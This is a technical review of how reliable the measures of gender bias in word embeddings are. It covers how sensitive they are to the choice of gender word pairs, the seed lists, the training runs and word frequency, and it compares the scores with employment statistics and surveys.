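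All ten word pairs gave the same sign for only about a quarter of the occupations with the cosine-difference score and RIPA, and for fewer than 15% with the neighbour score. If each sign were decided by a coin toss, all ten would match for about one occupation in 500, so the pairs' signs are clearly related. But the sign depends more on which pair is used than on whether the score is cosine-difference or RIPA. When these two scores used the same pair, their average kappa was 0.83.

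The last column of the table is harder to interpret because the standard deviation comes from about 48,000 frequent words, most of which have little to do with gender. Two scores drawn independently from a normal distribution differ by more than one standard deviation only 48% of the time, so the figures of 66% to 71% are higher than unrelated scores would produce. Either occupation scores are much more spread out than those of ordinary words, or some word pairs give occupations more female scores overall than other pairs do. In the first case, one standard deviation is a low threshold. For the cosine-difference score it is 0.053, so a drop from 0.30 to 0.20 counts as a relevant change even though the word is still strongly female.

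Capital letters also matter, because the Google News embedding has separate vectors for "she" and "She". When Zhang and colleagues capitalised the gender words and left the occupations alone, the kappa between the two versions of a pair averaged 0.39 to 0.43, depending on the score. With RIPA, "she" and "he" agreed fairly well with "She" and "He", with a kappa of 0.80. With the cosine-difference score, "gal" and "guy" had a kappa of only 0.03 with "Gal" and "Guy". This is probably because "Guy" is also a man's first name and "Gal" can be a first name, so the capitalised pair no longer contrasts two informal words for a woman and a man.

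### Why the sign flips

Each gender direction divides the embedding space into a female half and a male half, with the boundary at right angles to the direction. Tilting the direction tilts the boundary too, so any word between the old and new boundaries moves to the other half. For example, if two gender directions are 20 degrees apart, a word can lie 100 degrees from one and 80 degrees from the other, giving cosines of −0.17 and +0.17.

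For vectors that point in random directions, the share whose projection changes sign from one gender direction to another equals the angle between the two directions divided by 180 degrees. The difference vectors of the ten pairs have an average cosine of 0.5, or an angle of 60 degrees, so about a third of random vectors would change sign. That corresponds to a kappa of 0.33. The kappa of 0.45 for occupations is somewhat better, but this angle alone predicts most of the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues also found that pairs with more similar difference vectors agreed more often about occupations.

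Ethayarajh and colleagues claimed that replacing "man" and "woman" with "king" and "queen" would have a negligible effect on RIPA. When Zhang and colleagues made this replacement, 91 of the 320 occupations (28%) changed gender association. For randomly oriented vectors, that would correspond to an angle of about 51 degrees between the two pairs' difference vectors, so the pairs are far from interchangeable in this embedding.

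Words with strong gender associations are much less likely to change sign when the gender direction changes. Suppose a word has a cosine of 0.05 with one gender direction and the rest of its vector is random in 300 dimensions. The chance that its sign differs on a second gender direction, 60 degrees from the first, is about 31%. At a cosine of 0.08, the average for occupations in Bolukbasi and colleagues' DirectBias measure, the chance is about 21%, and at 0.30 it is around one in a thousand. Real vectors are not random, so these figures are only a rough guide, but they suggest that words such as "nurse" and "homemaker" will usually stay female, while words near the boundary will switch between female and male.

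Kappa counts a change from 0.01 to −0.01 the same as one from 0.30 to −0.30. Zhang and colleagues conclude that "a significant proportion" of the bias these measures find is an artefact of the measures. Their experiment supports this well for the sign of the score in weakly associated words, but a separate analysis of the highest-scoring words would be needed to show that it also holds for the strong stereotypes that made the subject famous.

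### Traits and animals

A score could be consistent and still wrong, so Zhang and colleagues also tested it on words whose gender they thought they knew. One list came from the Bem Sex Role Inventory, a 1974 list of traits that Americans considered desirable in men or in women. With related forms added, it had 27 male words, such as "ambitious" and "forceful", and 31 female ones, such as "gentle" and "gullible". The other list had 13 female and 13 male animal names, such as "lioness" and "rooster". These are the kappas between the listed gender and the sign of the score:

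| Words and score | she, he | woman, man | mother, father | female, male | Average of ten pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traits, cosine difference | 0.35 | 0.07 | 0.45 | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| Traits, RIPA | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| Traits, neighbour score | 0.27 | −0.01 | 0.46 | −0.04 | 0.18 |
| Animals, cosine difference | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| Animals, RIPA | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.35 |
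| Animals, neighbour score | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.15 |

The animal list is evenly balanced, so its kappas can be converted directly into numbers of correctly classified words. The cosine-difference score classified 20 of the 26 animals correctly with "she" and "he", but only 14 with "female" and "male", one more than guessing would give on average. No pair was best for everything. "Mother" and "father", the best pair for traits, did poorly on animals.

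The poor results for traits do not by themselves show that the scores are invalid. The inventory records what people in the 1970s approved of, and a news corpus may not contain the same associations. Some of the words also have other common meanings in news. "Tender" can mean a bid for a contract, "yielding" often describes bonds, and "understanding" can mean an agreement between governments.

The animal words are a fairer test, because gender is part of the meaning of a word like "lioness", but that list has similar problems. The male animals include "drone", "buck" and "ram", which have other common meanings, and Zhang and colleagues point out that "lion" can refer to either sex. These problems don't explain as easily why the neighbour score classifies "bull" as female when it uses the pair "woman" and "man". In Bolukbasi and colleagues' check, each pair correctly classified at least 75%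 of the words that crowd workers considered gendered by definition, so the pairs seem to work better on the words that first come to mind when people think of gender.

### Target words and their forms

The choice of target word can matter as much as the choice of gender pair. Zhang and colleagues took 230 occupations and compared the gender of each with that of its plural, its capitalised form and its form in all capitals:

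| Score | Plural | Capitalised | All capitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine difference | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| RIPA | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.32 |
| Neighbour score | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.40 |

These kappas are averages over the ten pairs. With "she" and "he", the cosine-difference score classifies "surgeon" as male and "surgeons" as female. The explanation is again geometric, but here the boundary between male and female stays fixed, and changing the word from singular to plural moves it to the other side. The neighbour score was the least consistent across gender pairs but is the most consistent here, probably because "surgeon" and "surgeons" share many of their nearest neighbours.

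Some differences in gender association between forms of the same word may reflect real differences in how the text uses them. Capitalised occupations such as "Baker" and "Butler" are also surnames, and writers may use a plural in different contexts from a singular. But anyone who reports that an embedding associates surgeons with men should at least check both the singular and the plural.

Choosing neutral words for comparison is also difficult. Ethayarajh and colleagues randomly sampled 200 frequent words that were on neither of their lists of gendered words, and expected them to be unrelated to gender. But the sample included "hormonal", whose female association in the embedding was 0.55 by RIPA, stronger than the average of 0.45 for the words they had classed as stereotyped.

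A WEAT result also depends on which target words serve as the contrast. If mathematics words lean male by 0.2 on average and arts words are neutral, the difference between the groups is the same as if mathematics words were neutral and arts words leaned female by 0.2. The effect size is also the same if the scores have the same spread. *ML-EAT* (2024) describes two WEAT results with the same sign and similarly large effect sizes but different underlying patterns, and proposes a multilevel test to tell such cases apart.

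The groups being compared can also differ in more than one way. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) applied WEAT to job advertisements using two recent embedding models, one from the Gemma family and one from Qwen3. Twenty advertisements used words such as "competitive" and "decisive", and twenty used words such as "collaborative" and "supportive". The first group was closer to the male words, with effect sizes between 1.01 and 1.45. But the job titles also differed, for example "Senior Sales Strategist" versus "Patient Care Coordinator". The results for titles, 1.42 and 1.45, may therefore be due more to which jobs people associate with women than to the style of the advertisements.

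### Steering WEAT with single words

Since WEAT's effect size is always 2 or −2 when each of its four lists has only one word, whoever picks the gender words can choose between the two most extreme results. Ethayarajh and colleagues demonstrate this with "door" and "curtain":

| Gender words, in order | Score of "door" minus score of "curtain" | Effect size | p-value | WEAT's verdict on "door" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
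| masculine, feminine | 0.021 | 2 | 0 | more male |
| girlish, boyish | −0.042 | −2 | 0.5 | inconclusive |
| woman, man | 0.071 | 2 | 0 | more female |

They did the same with "dog" and "cat". When they used "womanly" and "manly", the difference between the two animal words was only 0.001, but the effect size was still 2.

With two target words, the p-value cannot mean much, because there are only two ways to assign the words to the groups. The p-value is 0 if the actual assignment gives the larger difference, since no other assignment exceeds it, and 0.5 if it gives the smaller one. Ethayarajh and colleagues nevertheless call the results with a p-value of zero highly significant. The verdict of "inconclusive" is due only to the order of the gender words. With "boyish" first and "girlish" second, the difference would be +0.042, the effect size 2 and the p-value 0, and "door" would count as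 more male.

Longer lists of target words, such as those Caliskan-Islam and colleagues used, solve both problems but not the disagreement over "door". It scores as more male than "curtain" when measured with "masculine" and "feminine", but more female when measured with "woman" and "man". Zhang and colleagues found the same instability for occupations, and it affects the score on which WEAT is built. Kitahara and Yamaguchi improved on single gender words by using Caliskan-Islam and colleagues' eight-word lists of pronouns and family terms. Repeating the test with a second pair of lists would show how much their effect sizes depend on that choice.

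### What published lists contain

Antoniak and Mimno (2021), in *Bad Seeds*, collected 178 word lists from 18 highly cited papers on measuring bias. ("Seeds" are the words on such lists.) They traced the lists to these sources, and some papers used more than one:

| Source of the words | Papers, out of 18 | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The corpus under study | 7 | unsuitable words get in unless someone checks |
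| Earlier papers on bias | 7 | words may differ in frequency and meaning in a new corpus |
| Psychology and other social sciences | 6 | researchers may trust the list without checking it |
| The researchers' own selection | 5 | the researchers' own biases |
| Dictionaries and other word collections | 3 | checks made for one subject may not hold for another |
| Crowd workers | 2 | popular stereotypes become part of the list |
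| Government population data | 2 | a focus on the United States and crude categories |

Several word lists contain the associations they are meant to measure. One list for "domestic work" includes "mom" and "mum", so a test would find a link between women and housework even if the corpus contained no stereotype. A list for "ugliness" includes "fat" and "wrinkled", and a widely used list of unpleasant words includes "cancer", which may appear more often with one group than another in some corpora.

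Antoniak and Mimno also measured how well a direction separates the two lists that define it. They ranked the whole vocabulary along the direction and defined coherence as the difference between the two lists' average ranks, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. In an embedding trained on Wikipedia articles, Caliskan-Islam and colleagues' eight female and eight male words scored 0.91. A much longer pair of lists, with words such as "countrywoman", "sororal" and "witches" opposite "countryman", "fraternal" and "wizards", scored 0.38. Two lists of surnames meant to represent Black and white Americans scored 0.05, and these lists share nineteen of their twenty names.

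Although low coherence is a clear warning, high coherence is weak evidence that a direction represents the intended idea. In an embedding of *New York Times* articles, a randomly generated list of "mile", "yards" and similar words had a coherence of almost 1 when paired with one containing "example" and "instance".

#### Two case studies

Antoniak and Mimno imagine a scholar who wants to know whether book reviewers portray women more negatively in some genres than in others. They trained one set of embeddings on romance reviews from the website Goodreads and another on its history and biography reviews, then compared six published lists of female words with a list of unpleasant words. The six lists gave similar results for romance but widely varying results for history and biography. Some lists showed a large difference between the genres and others showed no significant difference, so the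 scholar's conclusion would depend on which list they used.

The example probably exaggerates the problem, because a scholar looking for words that mean "woman" would have good reason to reject two of the six lists. One consists of stereotypically female occupations such as "nanny" and "receptionist", and the other of words such as "nun", "heroine" and "noblewoman". But all six were published under labels that included "female", and someone who copied a list without reading it could have used any of them.

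The way words are paired can also change the result. In the *New York Times* embedding, Bolukbasi and colleagues' ten pairs produced one dominant principal component, with "herself", "ms" and "her" at one end and "himself" and "his" at the other. When Antoniak and Mimno shuffled the words so that most lost their natural partners, no single component dominated, and the words at the ends of the first component were harder to recognise as male or female. With pairs for social class, such as "richest" and "poorest", shuffling instead produced a component that explained more variance than the one from the natural pairs. A direction based on the average difference avoids this dependence on pairing.

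Even with the natural pairs, the male end of the component included "baseball", "pitching" and "syndergaard". The articles date from mid-April to the end of June 2016, when Noah Syndergaard was pitching for the New York Mets. In a small corpus, current events can influence what the gender direction measures.

#### A reproduction

van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Badder Seeds*, rebuilt these experiments without the original code, which Antoniak and Mimno had not released. They reproduced most of the results, including the wide variation between female lists and the loss of a clear gender component after shuffling.

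Antoniak and Mimno found that the more similar two lists are, the less variance the first component explains. The correlation was −0.67 for random lists of nouns in the Wikipedia embedding, and they reported similar trends in their other corpora. Van der Togt and colleagues found the same trend for Wikipedia and the *New York Times*, but it was almost absent or slightly reversed for the two sets of book reviews. A rule for choosing lists that works in one corpus therefore needs checking in each new corpus.

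### Making lists more dependable

None of this means that word lists are useless, and Antoniak and Mimno themselves consider them useful and probably unavoidable. The simplest remedy is to use more pairs. Suppose that two researchers each average the differences of *N* gender pairs, with no pairs in common, and that all the differences have length one and a cosine of *c* with one another. The cosine between the two researchers' directions is then

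$$\frac{c}{\frac{1}{N} + \frac{N-1}{N}\,c}$$

If *c* = 0.5 and two researchers use one pair each, the cosine between their gender directions is 0.5, and they disagree about the gender of a third of randomly oriented words. The disagreement falls to 20% with four pairs each, 14% with ten and 10% with twenty. Zhang and colleagues tested pairs one at a time, so their kappas describe the least favourable case. A researcher who averages all ten pairs should get considerably more stable results.

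The choice of gendered words also affects bias scores in language models, which researchers test with different methods. *Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings* (2025) compares results for 94 gender pairs with results for seven common ones. With seven pairs, the scores fell and a couple were no longer significant, but the effect sizes stayed the same or rose slightly. The paper concludes that bias detection is only "slightly sensitive" to the choice of gendered words.

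The formula assumes that new pairs are as good as the old ones, and the long list with "sororal" and "fraternal" shows what can happen when they are worse. Averaging also removes only the errors that differ from pair to pair, so a longer list still reduces gender to two categories if every pair in it does.

Joseph and Morgan (2020) offer some evidence that well-chosen measures capture more than quirks of the words. They compared publicly available embeddings with surveys of people's beliefs on seventeen dimensions of meaning. The two matched closely on average, and much more closely for gender than for race.

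#### Choosing the words

Antoniak and Mimno advise researchers to find out where a list came from, define the concept it is meant to represent, and check the words' frequency, part of speech, similarity and pairing. Above all, they recommend repeating the measurement with a different list for the same concept, which WEAT's permutation test can't replace. They also want researchers to publish every list in full and explain their choice. For one of the 18 papers, they could not find the complete list. van der Togt and colleagues have released software that runs the checks on any list.

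*Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues, 2025) gives more specific rules. These are meant for counting how often a text mentions each group, but most also apply to embeddings. Each word should be a correctly spelled label for a group or its members, belong to only one group, and carry no stereotype, which rules out "nurse" as a word for women. It should not be a compound or a person's name. The rules would exclude "Mary" and "John" from Bolukbasi and colleagues' list, and "man" is doubtful because it can also mean humanity.

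Görge and colleagues add that a complete set of lists contains each word's counterpart, singular and plural forms, and enough words that adding more no longer changes the result. They collect candidates from several runs of a language model, remove those that never occur in the corpus, and check the most frequent remaining words by hand. The rule about when to stop adding words is especially useful for gender directions, since a researcher can plot the scores of a few occupations against the number of word pairs and see whether they level off.

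Two papers from 2026 go further towards testing word lists before use. *A Simulation-Based Slope Metric for Anchor List Reliability in Word Embedding Spaces* proposes a measure of how reliable a list is. *Anchoring race* compares sets of first names for building a race direction and checks them against human ratings. Names from sub-Saharan Africa and Europe gave more stable directions than other categories and correlated most strongly with the ratings, while American names generalised less well. The same procedure would work for gender pairs.

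Human ratings can also replace the word lists. Neu, Dillon and Erk compute a direction from people's ratings of words and use it to study the grammar of verbs. This avoids having to choose between seed words such as "woman" and "she", but the researcher still has to decide which words people should rate and what to ask about them.

A scale can be uneven even when its word lists are balanced. *Whose Centre Holds?* (2026), a paper on race, points out that subtracting one list's average from the other's assumes that both ends are symmetrical and equally informative, whereas one group may be the unstated norm. For gender, "he" and "man" have long served as general terms for people, so the male end of a gender direction may partly represent people in general. Scoring words unrelated to gender would show whether they cluster around zero or lean to one side.

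## Agreement across training runs, formulas and word frequencies

Even with a fixed list of gender words, retraining an embedding can change a word's score. Skip-gram and GloVe both start from random vectors, and skip-gram also draws its decoys at random, so two runs on the same corpus give different embeddings. To measure the effect on scores, Du and colleagues trained 32 embeddings, each with a different random seed (the number that fixes the random choices), for each combination of the two algorithms and three corpora. The corpora were the Reddit forums AskScience and AskHistorians and a collection of Wikipedia articles. In all 192 embeddings, they calculated cosine-difference scores, RIPA and neighbour scores with 23 gender pairs. Their target words ranged from a list of 76 occupations to each corpus's full vocabulary.

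### Repeating the training

Du and colleagues summarise agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC). Imagine a table of scores with one column for each training run. The ICC is the share of the variation in the table that comes from lasting differences between the rows:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{rows}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{rows}} + \sigma^2_{\text{columns}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}}$$

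The column term accounts for some runs giving higher scores overall, and the error term accounts for the remaining variation. Identical columns give an ICC of 1. By convention, values below 0.5 are poor, values from 0.5 to 0.75 are moderate, and values above 0.75 are good.

Most target words and most gender pairs had an ICC above 0.6, whichever formula Du and colleagues used. Rare words were less repeatable. In the skip-gram embeddings of Wikipedia, 0.1% of the full vocabulary had an ICC below 0.5, compared with 0.01% of a list of 10,000 common words. The second figure is a single word, so the tenfold difference is uncertain, but more frequent words were also more repeatable in a regression across the full vocabularies.

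For a gender pair, the rows of the table are target words, and a high ICC means that the runs agree on which words are more female. For a target word, the rows are the 23 gender pairs. Disagreement between gender pairs raises this second ICC, so it is an odd guide to whether a word such as "nurse" has a stable score. Suppose the scores of "nurse" vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.02. If they vary between gender pairs with a standard deviation of 0.05, the ICC is 0.0025/(0.0025 + 0.0004), or 0.86. If the pairs agree more closely, with a standard deviation of 0.01, the ICC falls to 0.20, although the average score of "nurse" is just as repeatable. The standard deviation of that average across runs measures how far it moves.

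### Why the formulas seem to disagree

To compare formulas, Du and colleagues averaged the scores over the 32 runs and gave each formula a column. They used a version of the ICC without the column term, so a formula that gives uniformly higher scores does not count as disagreeing. Most words and gender pairs still had low ICCs, and Du and colleagues suggest that the formulas may measure very different aspects of gender bias. Yet the scores of target words correlate strongly, at 0.92 between the cosine difference and RIPA, 0.90 between the cosine difference and the neighbour score, and 0.84 between RIPA and the neighbour score.

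One likely reason is that the formulas produce scores on different scales. Multiplying all of a formula's scores by ten leaves its correlations unchanged, but the ICC counts the difference in size as disagreement. Without the column term, the ICC equals the average covariance between formulas divided by their average variance. The correlations above and the three scores' standard deviations in the Google News embedding (0.053, 0.239 and 0.431) give an ICC of 0.48, which counts as poor. With equal standard deviations, the same correlations would give 0.89. Du and colleagues define agreement in terms of "normalised magnitude", but the calculation they describe doesn't put the formulas on a common scale.

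A word's ICC could be low even with a common scale, because it depends on how the word's score changes from one gender pair to another. Suppose a word of length one has a projection score of 0.2 for both the she/he pair and the woman/man pair. In the Google News embedding, after scaling to length one, the vectors for "she" and "he" are 0.88 apart and those for "woman" and "man" are 0.68 apart. The word's cosine differences are therefore 0.18 and 0.14, even though its projection scores are equal and the two formulas rank words identically within each pair.

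The low ICCs are therefore weak evidence that the formulas measure different things. But the correlations still allow real disagreement. If the scores were normally distributed around zero, two formulas with a correlation of 0.92 would assign opposite genders to about 13% of words, and two with a correlation of 0.84 would do so for about 18%.

### A stable average of unstable pairs

Du and colleagues also checked whether the 23 gender pairs give consistent scores, using Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that psychologists use to check whether the questions in a test belong together. If questions measure the same thing, people who score high on one tend to score high on the others, and total scores spread out more than they would if the questions were unrelated. With *N* gender pairs in place of questions, alpha is

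$$\alpha = \frac{N}{N-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_{\text{total}}^2}\right)$$

where σ²ᵢ is the variance of the scores from one pair and σ²_total the variance of the summed scores. Values of 0.7 or more count as acceptable, and the 23 pairs mostly reached that level.

This seems to conflict with the frequent changes of sign that Zhang and colleagues found when they switched from one pair to another. But alpha describes the sum of the scores, not the individual pairs, and it rises with the number of pairs. If all the scores have the same variance and an average correlation of *r* with one another, the formula becomes

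$$\alpha = \frac{N r}{1 + (N-1)\,r}$$

With 23 pairs, an alpha of 0.7 requires an average correlation between pairs of only 0.09. If the scores are normally distributed around zero, two gender pairs with that correlation would assign opposite genders to about 47% of words, close to the 50% expected by chance.

Zhang and colleagues' pairs agreed much better than this. They disagreed about the gender of roughly 28% of occupations, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.65. Twenty-three pairs of that quality would have an alpha of 0.98, so the two findings are compatible. But an alpha of 0.7 is a modest standard for studying single words, since two lists of 23 pairs with that alpha would disagree on the sign of about a quarter of the words.

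The list also contains fewer than 23 independent measurements. Eight of its pairs are plurals of other pairs, such as "boys" and "girls", and "his" appears twice, once with "her" and once with "hers". These near-duplicates raise alpha without adding much information. The plurals were less repeatable across training runs than the singulars.

Du and colleagues then applied alpha to six WEAT lists of eight target words each. Most were acceptable, but the results depended on the corpus. The mathematics words had high alphas in AskScience and low, widely varying ones in AskHistorians, presumably because historians have less reason to use "algebra" and "addition" in similar contexts.

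### The effect of the algorithm

A regression on the target words' ICCs divides the variation in reliability among possible sources:

| Source | Repeatability across runs | Agreement between formulas |
|---|---|---|
| Properties of the word, and the formula in the first column | 32.6% | 5.8% |
| Training algorithm | 18.0% | 43.1% |
| Corpus | 1.1% | 2.7% |
| Unexplained | 48.2% | 48.4% |

The strongest predictor of a word's repeatability was how little its vector moved between runs, which is true almost by definition. The choice of formula accounted for only 0.4%.

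Differences in scale may again partly explain why the algorithm has a large effect on agreement between formulas. RIPA, unlike the other two scores, depends on the lengths of the vectors, which differ between algorithms.

The percentages for algorithm and corpus are rough because they are estimated from only two algorithms and three corpora. The algorithms also ran with different default settings. Skip-gram used a 5-word window and 5 passes through the corpus, while GloVe used a 15-word window and 15 passes. Du and colleagues warn that their results do not establish which algorithm is more reliable. When they reduced the skip-gram vectors to 100 numbers or the training to three passes, the individual values changed but the overall pattern did not.

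### Frequent words lean male

A score can be the same in every run and still reflect something other than gender. In *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2022) found that scores also depend on how common the target word is. They calculated cosine-difference scores for whole vocabularies, using the eight female and eight male words from WEAT. In a published GloVe embedding, roughly the 3,200 most frequent words leaned male on average and rarer words leaned female. In the Google News embedding, the 100 most frequent words leaned strongly male. The results were similar when they trained their own embeddings on the 2021 English Wikipedia. Frequent words had male scores with both algorithms, and rare words had female scores with GloVe.

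*Gender Bias in Word Embeddings* (Caliskan, Ajay and colleagues, 2022) reported a similar pattern in a GloVe embedding of web pages. Of the 1,000 most frequent words, 77% were closer to the male words than to the female ones, compared with 65% of the top 10,000 and 55% of the top 100,000. Excluding the top 10,000 from the last group lowers its share to about 54%. Caliskan and colleagues interpreted the pattern as a fact about English, calling it direct evidence of a "masculine default" in everyday language. Potka et al. have since extended the analysis to large language models.

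#### The shuffled Wikipedia

Frequent words might really have a larger share of male words among their neighbours. To test this, Valentini and colleagues shuffled all the words of Wikipedia and trained new embeddings on the result. Shuffling keeps each word's frequency but makes its neighbours arbitrary, so a sound measure should find no gender associations. They averaged each word's scores over five shuffled versions.

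With both algorithms, scores still became more male as words became more frequent, and the effect was large for words that occurred more than about 10,000 times. GloVe again gave rare words female scores, while skip-gram gave them slightly male ones.

Valentini and colleagues suggest that the scores reflect a difference in frequency between the gender words. "He" occurs 11.8 million times in their Wikipedia corpus and "she" 3.5 million times, and the eight male words together are about three times as common as the eight female ones. If embeddings place words of similar frequency near one another, a very common target word will lie closer to "he" than to "she" whatever its meaning. Ethayarajh and colleagues had already argued from theory that cosine scores are inaccurate when gender words differ in frequency.

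Valentini and colleagues acknowledge that the rarity of "she" is also a kind of gender bias. But it differs from a stereotype about which words are associated with women, and a researcher can measure it by counting pronouns.

The same pattern appears in shuffled text, which has no associations, so Caliskan and colleagues' figures are weaker evidence of a masculine default. This does not show that the whole 77% is an artefact, because frequency may influence the vectors more in shuffled text, where nothing else can organise them, than in real text. Training on a shuffled copy of the web pages and comparing the two percentages would better show how much of the effect remains after accounting for frequency.

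#### Counting instead

Valentini and colleagues compared the embeddings with a score that uses only co-occurrence counts:

$$\text{PMI}(w, F) - \text{PMI}(w, M) = \log \frac{p(w \mid F)}{p(w \mid M)}$$

where *F* and *M* are the female and male word lists and *p*(*w* | *F*) is the probability of finding *w* near any word in *F*. In real and shuffled text alike, the average of this score hardly changed with the frequency of the target word, though it leaned slightly male throughout. Individual scores for rare words were noisy.

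The count-based score doesn't use the embedding geometry, and it also weights the gender words differently from the cosine-difference score. It pools all occurrences of the female words, and "she" and "her" make up 86% of these, so it mainly reflects pronouns. The cosine-difference score weights each word in the list equally, so "hers", with 5,706 occurrences, counts as much as "she".

The price is that the score misses second-order information, and synonyms contribute nothing unless the researcher adds them to the lists.

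### Making "he" rarer

In *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022) tested the frequency effect in real text. They deleted randomly chosen Wikipedia sentences containing "he" until the word occurred about 1 million, 100,000 or 10,000 times, while "she" stayed above 3 million. Because the deletions were random, the remaining uses of "he" should have much the same neighbouring words as before. They then scored about 4,400 words by their cosine similarity to "she" minus that to "he".

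Gender scores changed with all three algorithms as "he" became rarer. In GloVe, frequent words scored as more female and infrequent words as more male. When "he" was rare enough, "war" and "battle" scored as more female than "hostess", and "lioness" scored as more male than "wrestler". In skip-gram, only frequent words shifted. In FastText, an extension of skip-gram that builds word vectors from fragments of words, whole groups of words shifted towards female until the average score was female at every level of word frequency.

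These reversals come from extreme conditions. When "he" is cut to 10,000 occurrences, "she" is over 300 times as common, whereas in the original Wikipedia "he" is 3.4 times as common as "she". Deleting millions of sentences about men also removes many occurrences of "war" near "his" and "soldier". Some of the shift could therefore correctly reflect a text that mentions men less often. But Valentini and colleagues found similar shifts for "african" and "european" and for "rich" and "poor", which makes an explanation specific to men less likely.

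They also trained 78 embeddings on shuffled text with different window sizes, numbers of decoys and other settings. Similarity depended on word frequency in all of them, so changing the settings does not solve the problem. They recommend choosing female and male words with similar average frequencies, or duplicating documents until the frequencies match. Both are difficult with long lists, and no common female pronoun is as frequent as "he".

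### Confidence intervals

A score of 0.05 means little without an idea of its likely error. The count-based score has a simple formula for this, which Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2021), in *On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts*, derive by treating it as the logarithm of an odds ratio. If a target word occurs *f* times near female words and *m* times near male words, its 95% interval is approximately

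$$\text{score} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{1}{f} + \frac{1}{m}}$$

In a 2014 copy of Wikipedia, "nurse" scored 1.316, meaning it was 3.7 times as likely to appear near a female word as near a male one. The interval for that ratio would run from 3.0 to 4.6 if the co-occurrence counts were 200 and 160, but from 1.9 to 7.2 if they were 20 and 16. Real intervals should be wider, because the interval formula treats every co-occurrence as independent and one biography of a nurse can contribute dozens.

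By this method, most occupations had scores significantly different from zero. A permutation test on skip-gram scores, which shuffled the 16 gender words between the female and male lists, found only two such occupations. Valentini and colleagues conclude that permutation tests need longer lists to detect an association. That is reasonable, but the tests also address different uncertainties. The permutation test accounts for variation among the gender words, which the odds ratio treats as fixed, considering only uncertainty in the counts.

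#### Intervals for cosines

Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak use a Bayesian model to estimate a range of plausible values for each average cosine from the spread of the individual cosines. They compared a short list of gender words with 25 occupations in the Google News and GloVe embeddings. In both, gender words were about as close to occupations stereotyped for the other gender as to those stereotyped for their own. They conclude that lists this short usually give no strong reason to claim systematic bias.

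However, their model may miss real differences because it has no term for how close an occupation is to words for people in general, and this variation widens the ranges. Comparing the similarity of "nurse" to "she" with its similarity to "he" would cancel this variation.

They also simulated 10,000 WEAT results from random cosines and reported that about 38% had effect sizes at least as extreme as the 1.27 in their example. That percentage cannot be right for the simulation they describe. With eight target words in each group, an effect size of 1.27 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.64. A correlation that strong occurs by chance less than 1% of the time.

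#### Intervals for GloVe vectors

Vallebueno, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Uncertainty in Word Embeddings*, provide uncertainty intervals for GloVe. If the neighbour vectors and the corrections for each word stay fixed, finding the best vector for "nurse" becomes a weighted linear regression that predicts the logarithms of its co-occurrence counts. Standard regression theory then gives the uncertainty of the vector, which can be used to calculate the uncertainty of any cosine or WEAT score. Words with fewer co-occurrences get wider intervals.

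When GloVe-V was applied to a corpus of twentieth-century American texts, the WEAT effect for career and family was significantly larger than the effect for mathematics and arts (p below 0.001), but not significantly larger than that for science and arts (p = 0.11). The data were also insufficient to determine the order of the three words closest to "doctor" in a list of healthcare occupations. Neighbour scores are subject to the same uncertainty.

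GloVe-V works only for words that occur near more distinct words than the vectors have dimensions. In a corpus of *New York Times* articles, 36% of the vocabulary meets this condition with 300-dimensional vectors and 96% with 50-dimensional ones. The intervals do not include uncertainty from the neighbouring words' vectors or from the choice of documents. Vallebueno and colleagues suggest resampling documents as a separate check, since a word that is common in only a few documents can have a narrow GloVe-V interval and still depend heavily on those documents. The intervals also do not correct the frequency effect. A very common word can have a narrow interval around a score that leans male mainly because "he" is more frequent than "she".

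## What the scores predict outside the embedding

Even a repeatable gender score with a narrow interval may not correspond to anything outside the embedding. To check, researchers have compared scores with people's opinions, employment statistics and the behaviour of programs that use the vectors.

### Opinions and employment

Bolukbasi and colleagues had ten crowd workers judge each occupation as stereotypically female, stereotypically male or neutral. They compared these judgments with the occupations' projections onto the line from "he" to "she" in the Google News embedding. They also compared those projections with the ones from a GloVe embedding trained on web pages.

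Caliskan-Islam and colleagues used employment statistics instead. They calculated a cosine-difference score for each of 50 occupations in a GloVe embedding and divided it by the standard deviation of the word's cosines with the 16 gender words. They compared the scores with the percentage of women in each occupation, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. A second test compared the scores of 50 first names that both men and women have, such as "Kelly" and "Jordan", with the percentage of women among people with each name in the 1990 census.

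In *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes* (2018), Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues extended the comparison to the past. Their score is the difference between a word's distance from the average female vector and its distance from the average male vector. They applied it to the Google News embedding and to embeddings of American texts from each decade between 1910 and 1990. They compared the scores of occupations with census figures, and the scores of adjectives such as "headstrong" and "fickle" with surveys from 1977 and 1990 in which people rated how strongly they associated each word with men or women.

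| Score | Compared with | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Projection, Google News | crowd ratings of occupations | 0.51 |
| Projection, Google News | the same score in GloVe | 0.81 |
| Cosine difference, GloVe | women's share of 50 occupations, 2015 | 0.90 |
| Cosine difference, GloVe | women's share of 50 first names, 1990 | 0.84 |
| Distance difference, Google News | women's share of occupations, 2015 | 0.71 |
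| Distance difference, historical texts | women's share of occupations, weakest decade | 0.35 |
| Distance difference, historical texts | ratings of 230 adjectives, weaker survey | 0.31 |

The first two figures are Spearman correlations, which compare rankings. The last three are square roots of the r² values that Garg and colleagues report.

All of these correlations are far stronger than chance would produce, so the scores contain information about the world. It is less clear how much, since the correlation with employment in 2015 is 0.90 in one study and 0.71 in the other. The two studies used different embeddings, occupations and formulas, any of which could explain the gap.

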